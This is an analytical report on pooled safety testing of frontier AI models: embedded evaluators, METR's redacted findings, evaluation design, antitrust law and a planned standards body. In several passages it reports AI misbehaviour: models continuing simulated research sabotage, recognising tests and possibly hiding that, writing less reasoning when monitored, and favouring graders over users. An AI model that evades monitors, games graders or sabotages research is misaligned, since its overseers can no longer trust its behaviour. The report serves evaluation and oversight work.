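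AILuminate mainly tests a chatbot's reply to a single message. Developers worry more about what an agent might do over hundreds of steps, such as breaking into a network or sabotaging research. A shared test of those dangers takes much more work to build and run.

### Standards for reporting tests

Developers that can't agree on a test could at least describe their own tests the same way. In August 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers following it would explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, and what they did to bring out the model's full ability. They would also report the model's performance, a human score for comparison, and how they interpreted the result.

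Such a standard would have let readers of the 2025 hacking scores see immediately that the tasks differed, but not which model was better at hacking. Reporting standards are useful mainly because they are easy to adopt. A developer can follow one without showing a competitor its tests, and the reports may show which differences between tests are worth removing.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a different kind of standard, AEF-1, for documenting the conditions under which evaluators work. If an evaluator finds no problems after two days with a restricted version of a model, that result should count for less than a clean result after two months with full access.

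### Assessors inside the companies

In central review, one expert team re-examines every hospital's samples. The closest counterpart in AI is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access similar to that of a developer's own staff. Apollo Research argues for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), saying that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model in use.

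In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks and equipment at the company and could use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

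A month later OpenAI brought in four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly the company's monitoring | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
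| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different points in the run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

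Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

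Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms an assessor works under. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a few models, the models' unedited written reasoning and some of OpenAI's private tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether they can see more and covers their computing costs, but does not pay them. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

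Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because several of the year's incidents involved unreleased models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so someone outside the company's management will see the missing findings, but other developers won't.

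Transluce also says its access is not "employee-like". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

METR is the only organisation in these arrangements that works inside both companies, but it is answering different questions at each, so its results will not show which company's models are safer. Earlier in the year, METR came closer to central review in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single process for assessing the risk from AI agents inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including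 their written reasoning. This access covered unreleased models and went further than any the four competitors have given each other.

### What METR could and could not publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an assessor can find a great deal while the public may see little of the evidence. To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

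METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of test scores that had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. One team could get very different answers from the same company's data, so a common protocol would have to specify the analysis as well as the test.

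When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to standard tests. A shared set of tests run under one protocol would help determine which explanation is correct.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and list in general terms what they covered.

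Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since evidence about how quickly AI is improving its research would also help competitors improve theirs. But the redactions are meant to keep that evidence from the other developers in a testing network, who are the readers best able to check METR's reasoning. An assessor could partly address this by giving the full evidence to a second evaluator under the same duty of confidentiality and publishing whether that evaluator agreed.

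Assessors can catch errors that outsiders would miss. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

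In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since. Similarly, a pathologist might confirm a hospital's diagnosis but find that the slide was too poor to support it.

Assessors still depend heavily on the companies. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

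Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is the hardest to rebut, since a cooperative group can stop a hospital from enrolling patients, but METR can only publish its criticism or leave. Even so, METR published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, which would be surprising if METR were as captive as Gyges suggests.

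Apollo Research has proposed a common approach in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Developers would state specific safety claims, and assessors would try to verify or disprove them. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Assessors could test the same claims at every developer, even if they examined different records. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has likewise said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

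### Leaks, blind spots and easy tests

Prompts from a shared test may leak into training data, as private prompts can when a tester sends them through a competitor's API. MLCommons keeps some of its prompts secret, which gives partial protection and can help reveal a leak. If a model breaks the standard on 2% of the published prompts and 6% of the secret ones, its developer probably trained on the published ones, on purpose or by accident.

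Keeping test prompts secret helps less when a developer trains its model on many new prompts of the same kind. The model may then learn what graders reward instead of how to behave. Apollo Research reports, from its work with OpenAI, that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A network would therefore need some tests that look quite different from the published ones, and it would need to prevent developers from using its official grader to generate training rewards.

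A common standard can also cause every developer to miss the same kind of failure, if the standard omits it and they test only what the standard requires. Developers should therefore keep running their own tests, since together these will cover more kinds of failure. OpenAI already asks outside teams to test its models with their own methods, to supplement its standard evaluations. Open-ended testing like this should accompany a common standard, and any failure it finds could be added to the standard's next version.

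Tests also become too easy. When two models solve 38 and 40 of 40 challenges, the difference could be luck, and a better model couldn't score above 40. METR noted that this was happening to the tests Anthropic uses. One remedy is to score models on a scale that doesn't depend on a particular set of questions, so that testers can add harder problems and keep the same scale. AISI did this when it measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model.

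Such scales are less exact than they look, because someone has to estimate how long a person would take, and the longest tasks have the fewest human examples. METR uses a similar scale for software tasks, and METR (2026) lists research on how much the results depend on modelling assumptions. For deciding whether a model is dangerous, a rough estimate on a scale that extends beyond the model's abilities is still more useful than a precise score of 100%.

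### Models that recognise a test

The most serious objection to any test of how a model tends to behave is that the model may recognize the test and act differently. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's report on AISI's December 2026 findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that they were being monitored. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

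A model may behave well only because the situation looks like a test. Earlier in 2026, AISI placed models partway through a simulated attempt to sabotage research and recorded whether they continued it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Opus 4.7 may have been the safest of the four, or the best at recognising the test. AISI asked readers to interpret the results cautiously for this reason.

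Testers could report separately on the runs in which a model shows no sign of suspecting a test, but they would have few of them. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of 500 runs, 20 runs would remain. No failures in 20 runs would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, testers would need about 300 such runs, or about 7,500 runs in total. Even these might mislead, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they know they are being tested.

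Several methods partly address this problem. Testers can make scenarios more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by having models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. They also measured whether models could tell evaluation from real use, which any common protocol could do too. Goodfire's researchers will look inside models instead of relying on what the models write. Embedded assessors can examine records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so these records cannot replace artificial scenarios.

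Tests of ability suffer less from this problem, provided the model tries. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed at the time, but a model that fails may have held back. Developers should therefore treat a demonstrated ability as stronger evidence than an apparent inability, and common rules for acting on results could reflect this difference.

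### What to fix and what to change

Developers replace their models too often to keep a whole protocol unchanged for years, as hospitals can. They would have to hold constant the parts that make results comparable and replace the parts that no longer suit newer models.

| Keep the same for years | Change with each generation of models |
|---|---|
| The danger in question, such as breaking into an outside network | The tasks that test for it |
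| How graders treat refusals, cheating and partial success | The automatic grader, after people have checked it on the new models |
| The minimum effort testers must make to bring out a model's ability | The prompts, tools and time that this requires |
| The details every report must give, including version, safeguards and attempts | The scenarios that models have learned to recognise |
| The plan for analysing results | The reference models |
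| Who controls internet access and who can stop a test | The technical barriers, as models get better at escaping |

The safety rules for running a test can change what it measures. After its July incident, AISI tightened its agents' internet access and added live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model tested under the new rules may score lower than an equally capable one tested under the old rules, so anyone comparing AISI's results would have to treat the old and new versions as separate tests.

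The minimum effort is probably the hardest entry to specify. Identical prompts and tools would favour the models they suit, but scores wouldn't be comparable if each developer used its own. Testers could run each model both ways, using the common setup to compare models and the developer's best setup to better estimate what each model can do.

When the tasks change, testers need a way to compare old results with new ones. Suppose Model A scores 90% on this year's test and Model B scores 60% on next year's harder one. Testers can't tell which is more capable until they run Model A on the new test. If it scores 45%, Model B is ahead. Developers would therefore need to keep their previous models available to testers for at least one generation after replacing them. They would also need to switch to the new test on the same day, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning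 could set the date.

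## Does competition law let rival developers cooperate on safety?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, restricts agreements between competitors because they can use them to raise prices or avoid improving their products. This includes agreements between AI developers to use a common safety test or to switch to a new one on the same day. US law probably already lets developers warn each other about flaws and use the same tests. Agreeing to hold back a model is much riskier legally, and in 2026 US politicians argued over whether to allow it.

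### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as unlawful per se, which means illegal whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, and executives who take part can go to prison.

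Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". Whoever is suing must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible, but they can still lose if they could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. These cases can take years, and a company that loses to a private plaintiff normally pays three times the damage it caused. Company lawyers therefore tend to be cautious even about agreements they think are legal.

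Safety is hard to use as a defence under this test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional code that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and judges were to assess how the agreement affected competition. Developers that jointly delayed a dangerous model might therefore have to show that the delay helped competition, not just that it protected the public.

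Unlike sharing test results, agreeing to delay a release takes away each developer's freedom to decide what to sell and when. If the three companies with the best models all agree to wait six months, their customers must use older models in the meantime, and none of the three loses business to the others. A court could see this as a cartel agreement to restrict output.

Joint research can also hide an agreement to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a shared research programme on exhaust pollution to avoid competing to install cleaner equipment. The defendants settled without admitting wrongdoing.

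### Four kinds of cooperation

A developer is very unlikely to break competition law by telling competitors about a prompt that defeats its safeguards. The warning contains nothing about prices, it helps the others improve their products, and each decides for itself how to respond. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks in this way.

The risk rises if the companies then agree on a response, such as cutting off a particular customer, which could be an unlawful boycott. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, about Chinese companies that copy American models. Meserole said the Forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify copying, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

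Sharing results for unreleased models is harder to defend. Suppose Developer A is about to cut its prices because it expects Developer B to release a better model. Test results then show that B's model is months behind, so A doesn't cut its prices. The companies agreed only to exchange results, but customers pay more than they would have. Courts usually judge information exchanges by their effects, and they are most suspicious when a few large companies share details of their current or future plans.

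Developers could reduce this risk by sending results to a neutral host that tells the others only what they need for safety. METR's joint risk assessment of four developers in early 2026 worked roughly like this. If staff at one company need to see a competitor's results, they should have no say over prices or release dates.

A common test is usually lawful if it is open to everyone and companies are free to ignore it. Industries often agree on technical standards, but a dominant group can design one that its competitors will fail. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipe, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. In AI, large developers could choose a test that costs millions of dollars to run, or one that no downloadable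 model can pass. Outsiders should therefore have a say in the design, and small developers should be able to take the test at a reasonable price.

The fourth case, an agreement not to release any model that fails the test, carries the most legal risk. Just Security warns that a coordinated limit on releases could look like an output restraint and might be unlawful per se. A court might be more lenient if the agreement were a necessary part of a genuine certification scheme, but the companies would still have to overcome the engineers' case.

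Each developer could instead decide alone to hold back any model that fails, and publish that policy. This carries much less risk under competition law, provided the companies have not privately agreed to adopt matching policies. But it weakens the arrangement, because a developer that fears losing customers can change its policy and release the model.

### Why hospital groups rarely met this problem

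Hospitals in a cooperative group share protocols and patients' results, but not prices. The group restricts what a hospital does within a trial, but the hospital can treat patients outside the trial as it likes. After one group published the results of its blinatumomab trial, for example, no hospital needed its competitors' permission to use the drug or to continue using chemotherapy alone. The National Cancer Institute funds the groups and approves their large trials, so they are unlikely to be mistaken for a secret cartel.

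Hospitals have no general exemption from antitrust law. In 2002 a group of doctors sued over the national system that matches newly qualified doctors with training posts, claiming that it held down their pay, and in 2004 Congress passed a law to protect the system. That system is closer to hospitals' business than joint research is. In the childhood cancer research groups, the nearest thing to an antitrust complaint was Stephen Carter's warning before the 2000 merger that a drug company would have only one group to approach.

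### Legal routes that already exist

Developers that want more certainty already have several options.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1984, widened in 1993) | Courts must judge a joint research venture by its effects. If the members notify the government, they generally risk paying only the actual damage, not three times as much | Does not cover agreements that restrict how members market their own products |
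| Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (2004) | Similar protection for an organisation that sets standards | Does not extend to the companies that take part |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | An exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats or help each other against them | Does not cover most dangers specific to AI |
| Review letter from the Justice Department or advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission | The agency says how it views a specific plan | Often takes months, and does not stop private lawsuits |
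| General guidance from the two agencies | Shows companies what the agencies are likely to challenge | The agencies withdrew their main guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 |

Just Security argues that the 1984 law and the review letters are a poor fit for AI safety because researchers often need to warn each other quickly and have no formal contract. That is a good objection for urgent warnings about new flaws, but a weaker one for a permanent testing network, which would need a written agreement anyway, as the children's cancer groups needed a constitution. The network could notify the government under the 1984 law and ask for a review letter before it began work.

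The 2015 law would cover some AI incidents. When OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in other companies' software, for instance, details of those flaws were ordinary cybersecurity information. A finding that a model deceives its testers or helps with biological weapons probably would not count as cybersecurity information. Congress also let the law lapse when its ten-year term ended at the end of September 2025, then revived it for short periods, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. A developer would have to check that Congress had renewed it again before relying on it.

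That law is the main precedent for an AI exemption. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law, so Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. By August 2026 the agencies had not issued any such statement on AI safety.

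### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill modelled on the 2015 law. It contains two exemptions. One would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with certain AI risks. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, evaluation, release or use of AI.

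Both apply to six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that makes one of these dangers substantially more likely
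- unauthorised access that could lead to any of these dangers or that benefits one of the four countries.

A company sued for breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A company that received information would need internal controls to prevent any other use of it. Before a joint delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

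| What developers do | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Warn competitors about a vulnerability | Yes, if it relates to one of the six risks |
| Share results for unreleased models | Yes, for the same risks, but not general information about the models' quality or prices |
| Adopt a common test | It would cover help in building and running the test; a binding promise to use it is less clear |
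| Agree not to release a model that fails | Yes, after notifying the Justice Department |

The bill's six categories would usually not cover tests of whether chatbots flatter users or respond badly to risks to children. Developers could still run such tests jointly under existing law.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying. A summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Chinese companies used to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. But the second exemption could also cover an agreement by the leading American developers to stop training more powerful models for a year. The companies would need to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the bill sets no limit on the length of a delay.

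The notice would also be secret. Customers and smaller competitors could still sue, but they might not know why several companies had delayed their models at the same time.

The sponsors' summary says price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal, but the bill's clause ruling these out applies only to exchanges of information. Companies still could not use the second exemption to fix prices, since it covers only agreements to delay or limit models. But a joint decision to withhold a model from certain customers might closely resemble a boycott, and the exemption could protect it because the clause does not apply to such agreements.

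An earlier version of the bill gave the government more control. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Republican Representative Bob Latta offered in June, required notice to the Federal Trade Commission as well as the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department. Either could have removed the companies' protection by determining that the companies were unreasonably harming competition. Under the July bill, harm to competition alone would not be enough. Companies that prove good faith and the right purpose keep their protection unless the Attorney General shows in court that their actions would probably increase the overall security risk. The July bill did narrow some of the risks it covers, for example by dropping threats to "national economic security" from the clause on infrastructure.

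### The dispute of September 2026

The bill attracted little opposition until developers began to talk publicly about slowing down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported it. Three days later Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, Claims Journal reported. Lehane gave the example of airlines, which already help each other with safety.

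Google had taken a different view in July, when it endorsed the bill and said that clear rules would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The two positions are closer than they seem. OpenAI may well need no waiver to discuss tests and incidents, but Lehane's remark would be hard to defend if the three companies agreed to delay a model.

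On the same day as Lehane's remark, two Republican senators rejected any exemption. Ted Cruz accused AI executives of using warnings of disaster to lock in a monopoly, and Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the world's most powerful companies "collude together" (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, a repost of a Politico report). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was also suspicious. Cruz was, however, working with senators from both parties on a proposal to deal with catastrophic risks.

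Cruz and Hawley spoke at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill had gone to that committee, according to the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us (*A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). This may help explain why its supporters also tried to put the exemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. A person familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the Banks–Schiff bill had become part of it.

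The defence bill met opposition for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July because they opposed the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October the latest Senate text was still the one that had passed the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Antitrust experts were still debating in mid-November whether Congress should create an exemption. It is unclear whether the exemption was still in the defence bill by early December, so developers could not rely on it.

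### Should Congress create an exemption?

The best case for one is in a Just Security article by members of the Law Reform Institute, who are not neutral because the institute advised the bill's sponsors. The article identifies a problem that sharing information cannot solve. The US government has asked developers to let it review new frontier models for 30 days before release. If several developers thought 90 days would be safer, any one that waited alone could lose two months of sales to its competitors, so each might release after 30 days even though all of them would prefer to wait. An agreement to wait would fix this, but antitrust law treats that kind of agreement most harshly.

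Copying raises the same problem. A developer can make a powerful model harder for a foreign company to copy by releasing it only to trusted customers at first, but this achieves little if another American developer sells a similar model to everyone.

Antitrust law's actual effect on cooperation is less certain. Just Security cites Meserole's testimony and private remarks by developers' employees, who often say their lawyers discourage cooperation. Companies may also use the law as an excuse to keep useful information from competitors. If they still shared little after an exemption passed, that would show that commercial rivalry had been the larger obstacle.

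For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of AI. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred binding regulation before models are released, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first. A third thought a standards organisation could coordinate safety work within existing law.

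The experts disagreed about whether existing law could handle a joint delay. Several thought the rule of reason was flexible enough. Another objected that this would invite agencies and courts to weigh safety against lost competition, which they have little expertise to do and which the engineers' case arguably forbids. If judges could excuse an agreement on safety grounds, companies might ask them to excuse agreements that served other social goals. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology develops. At least one panellist was open to either.

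The safety objection is hard to answer, and it partly undermines the case for relying on guidance. If courts can't count public safety in favour of a delay, a supportive statement from the agencies won't protect developers from a customer who sues. Developers probably do need a new law to delay releases jointly. But the panel was asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, so its opposition is weak evidence about whether experts would object to protecting the exchange of incident reports and test results.

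Congress could protect exchanges of safety information, which give companies few opportunities to form a cartel, and let a regulator decide when a developer must delay a model. If the law required every developer to hold back a model that failed a particular test, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. If Congress did allow private agreements to delay models, it could limit each delay to a few months and require government approval and publication of the reasons, with any dangerous details removed.

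In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead without one. They are probably right about most pooled testing. The talks would need an agenda, a lawyer in the room and a rule against discussing prices or release plans, which are normal precautions when competitors meet.

### Europe and Britain

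An American exemption would not protect developers abroad. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. This defence gives developers a clearer way to argue that a safer model is a better product, but they would still have to show that customers gained from it.

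In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers were allowed to work together on technical problems, but not to agree that none of them would do better than the legal minimum. AI developers with a common safety test would similarly have to leave each other free to set a higher standard.

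British law has a similar prohibition and allows similar defences. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK regulator, published guidance on environmental agreements and invited companies to discuss their plans with it in advance. The same offer for AI safety would be useful, especially since Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. American developers that agreed to delay a model worldwide would need to satisfy the European and British authorities even if Congress had exempted them from US antitrust law.

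## Who would run, pay for and police an AI testing network?

Even if competition law lets developers pool their tests, somebody has to pay for the work and deal with companies that break the rules. In childhood cancer research, the National Cancer Institute does much of both. AI developers have no equivalent, though two partial substitutes emerged in September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, and six companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors.

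### One funder with a lot of power

The National Cancer Institute gives the Children's Oncology Group tens of millions of dollars a year in multiyear grants. To renew a grant, the group has to convince reviewers that its science is good. The institute also approves each large trial before it opens. Hospitals that ignore the group risk losing their place in the trials. The group itself gets most of its income from the institute, and could lose it by ignoring the institute.

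The same power makes the groups vulnerable. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the institute's parent agency, tried to cap overhead charges on grants at 15%, far below what many hospitals and universities charged. The courts blocked the cap. That spring the Trump administration proposed cutting the institute's 2026 budget by 37%, from about $7.2 billion to $4.5 billion. Until Congress rejected the cut early in 2026 and raised the budget slightly, the groups had to plan trials without knowing whether they would have the money.

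The Pediatric Brain Tumor Consortium was less fortunate. Since 1999 it had run early trials of new treatments for some of the childhood cancers whose outcomes have improved least. In August 2025 the institute said it would stop funding the consortium after March 2026 and move this kind of work to a network run by the Children's Oncology Group. Combining the two may have been sensible, but a single agency made the decision, whereas the four groups that merged in 2000 had chosen to do so. A month after the announcement, President Trump raised the budget of a federal programme for childhood cancer data from $50 million to $100 million a year.

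An AI testing network that relied on one government would face the same risk, probably more severely, because governments change their minds about AI more often than about childhood cancer. Companies could easily pay instead. A network that employed 150 specialists at $600,000 each and spent $60 million on computing would need $150 million a year, about what all the US cooperative groups together received in the 2000s. That is 0.5% of the $30 billion in new funding that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

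Company money would also make the network dependent on its funders. If three developers each pay a third of the budget and one leaves, the network loses $50 million, or the other two must each pay half as much again. Staff writing a critical report would know this even if no company threatened to leave. With ten equal members, one departure would remove only 10% of the budget. Members could also pay for several years in advance, so that a company that left in anger would not get its money back.

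### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI. He argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the mental abilities of a person is probably only a few years away. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that the body would test frontier models for signs of deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as computer security and biology, and would update the tests every quarter. Developers could submit a model 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but the tests could become compulsory once they had proved effective.

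Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers to lead the board. Companies would supply most of the computing power and staff. Besides testing, the proposed body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The model for this was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

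On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on this idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details of the plan come from unnamed people who spoke to one news site, The Information. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Dario Amodei's public call for restraint on 12 September. Later that month The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 and would do so without government oversight.

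Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted that oversight at first. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller summary of The Information's report, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

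According to 李, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as its founders tentatively call it, would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The first two would cover much of what a pooled testing network needs. But the founders have not said what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave that to others.

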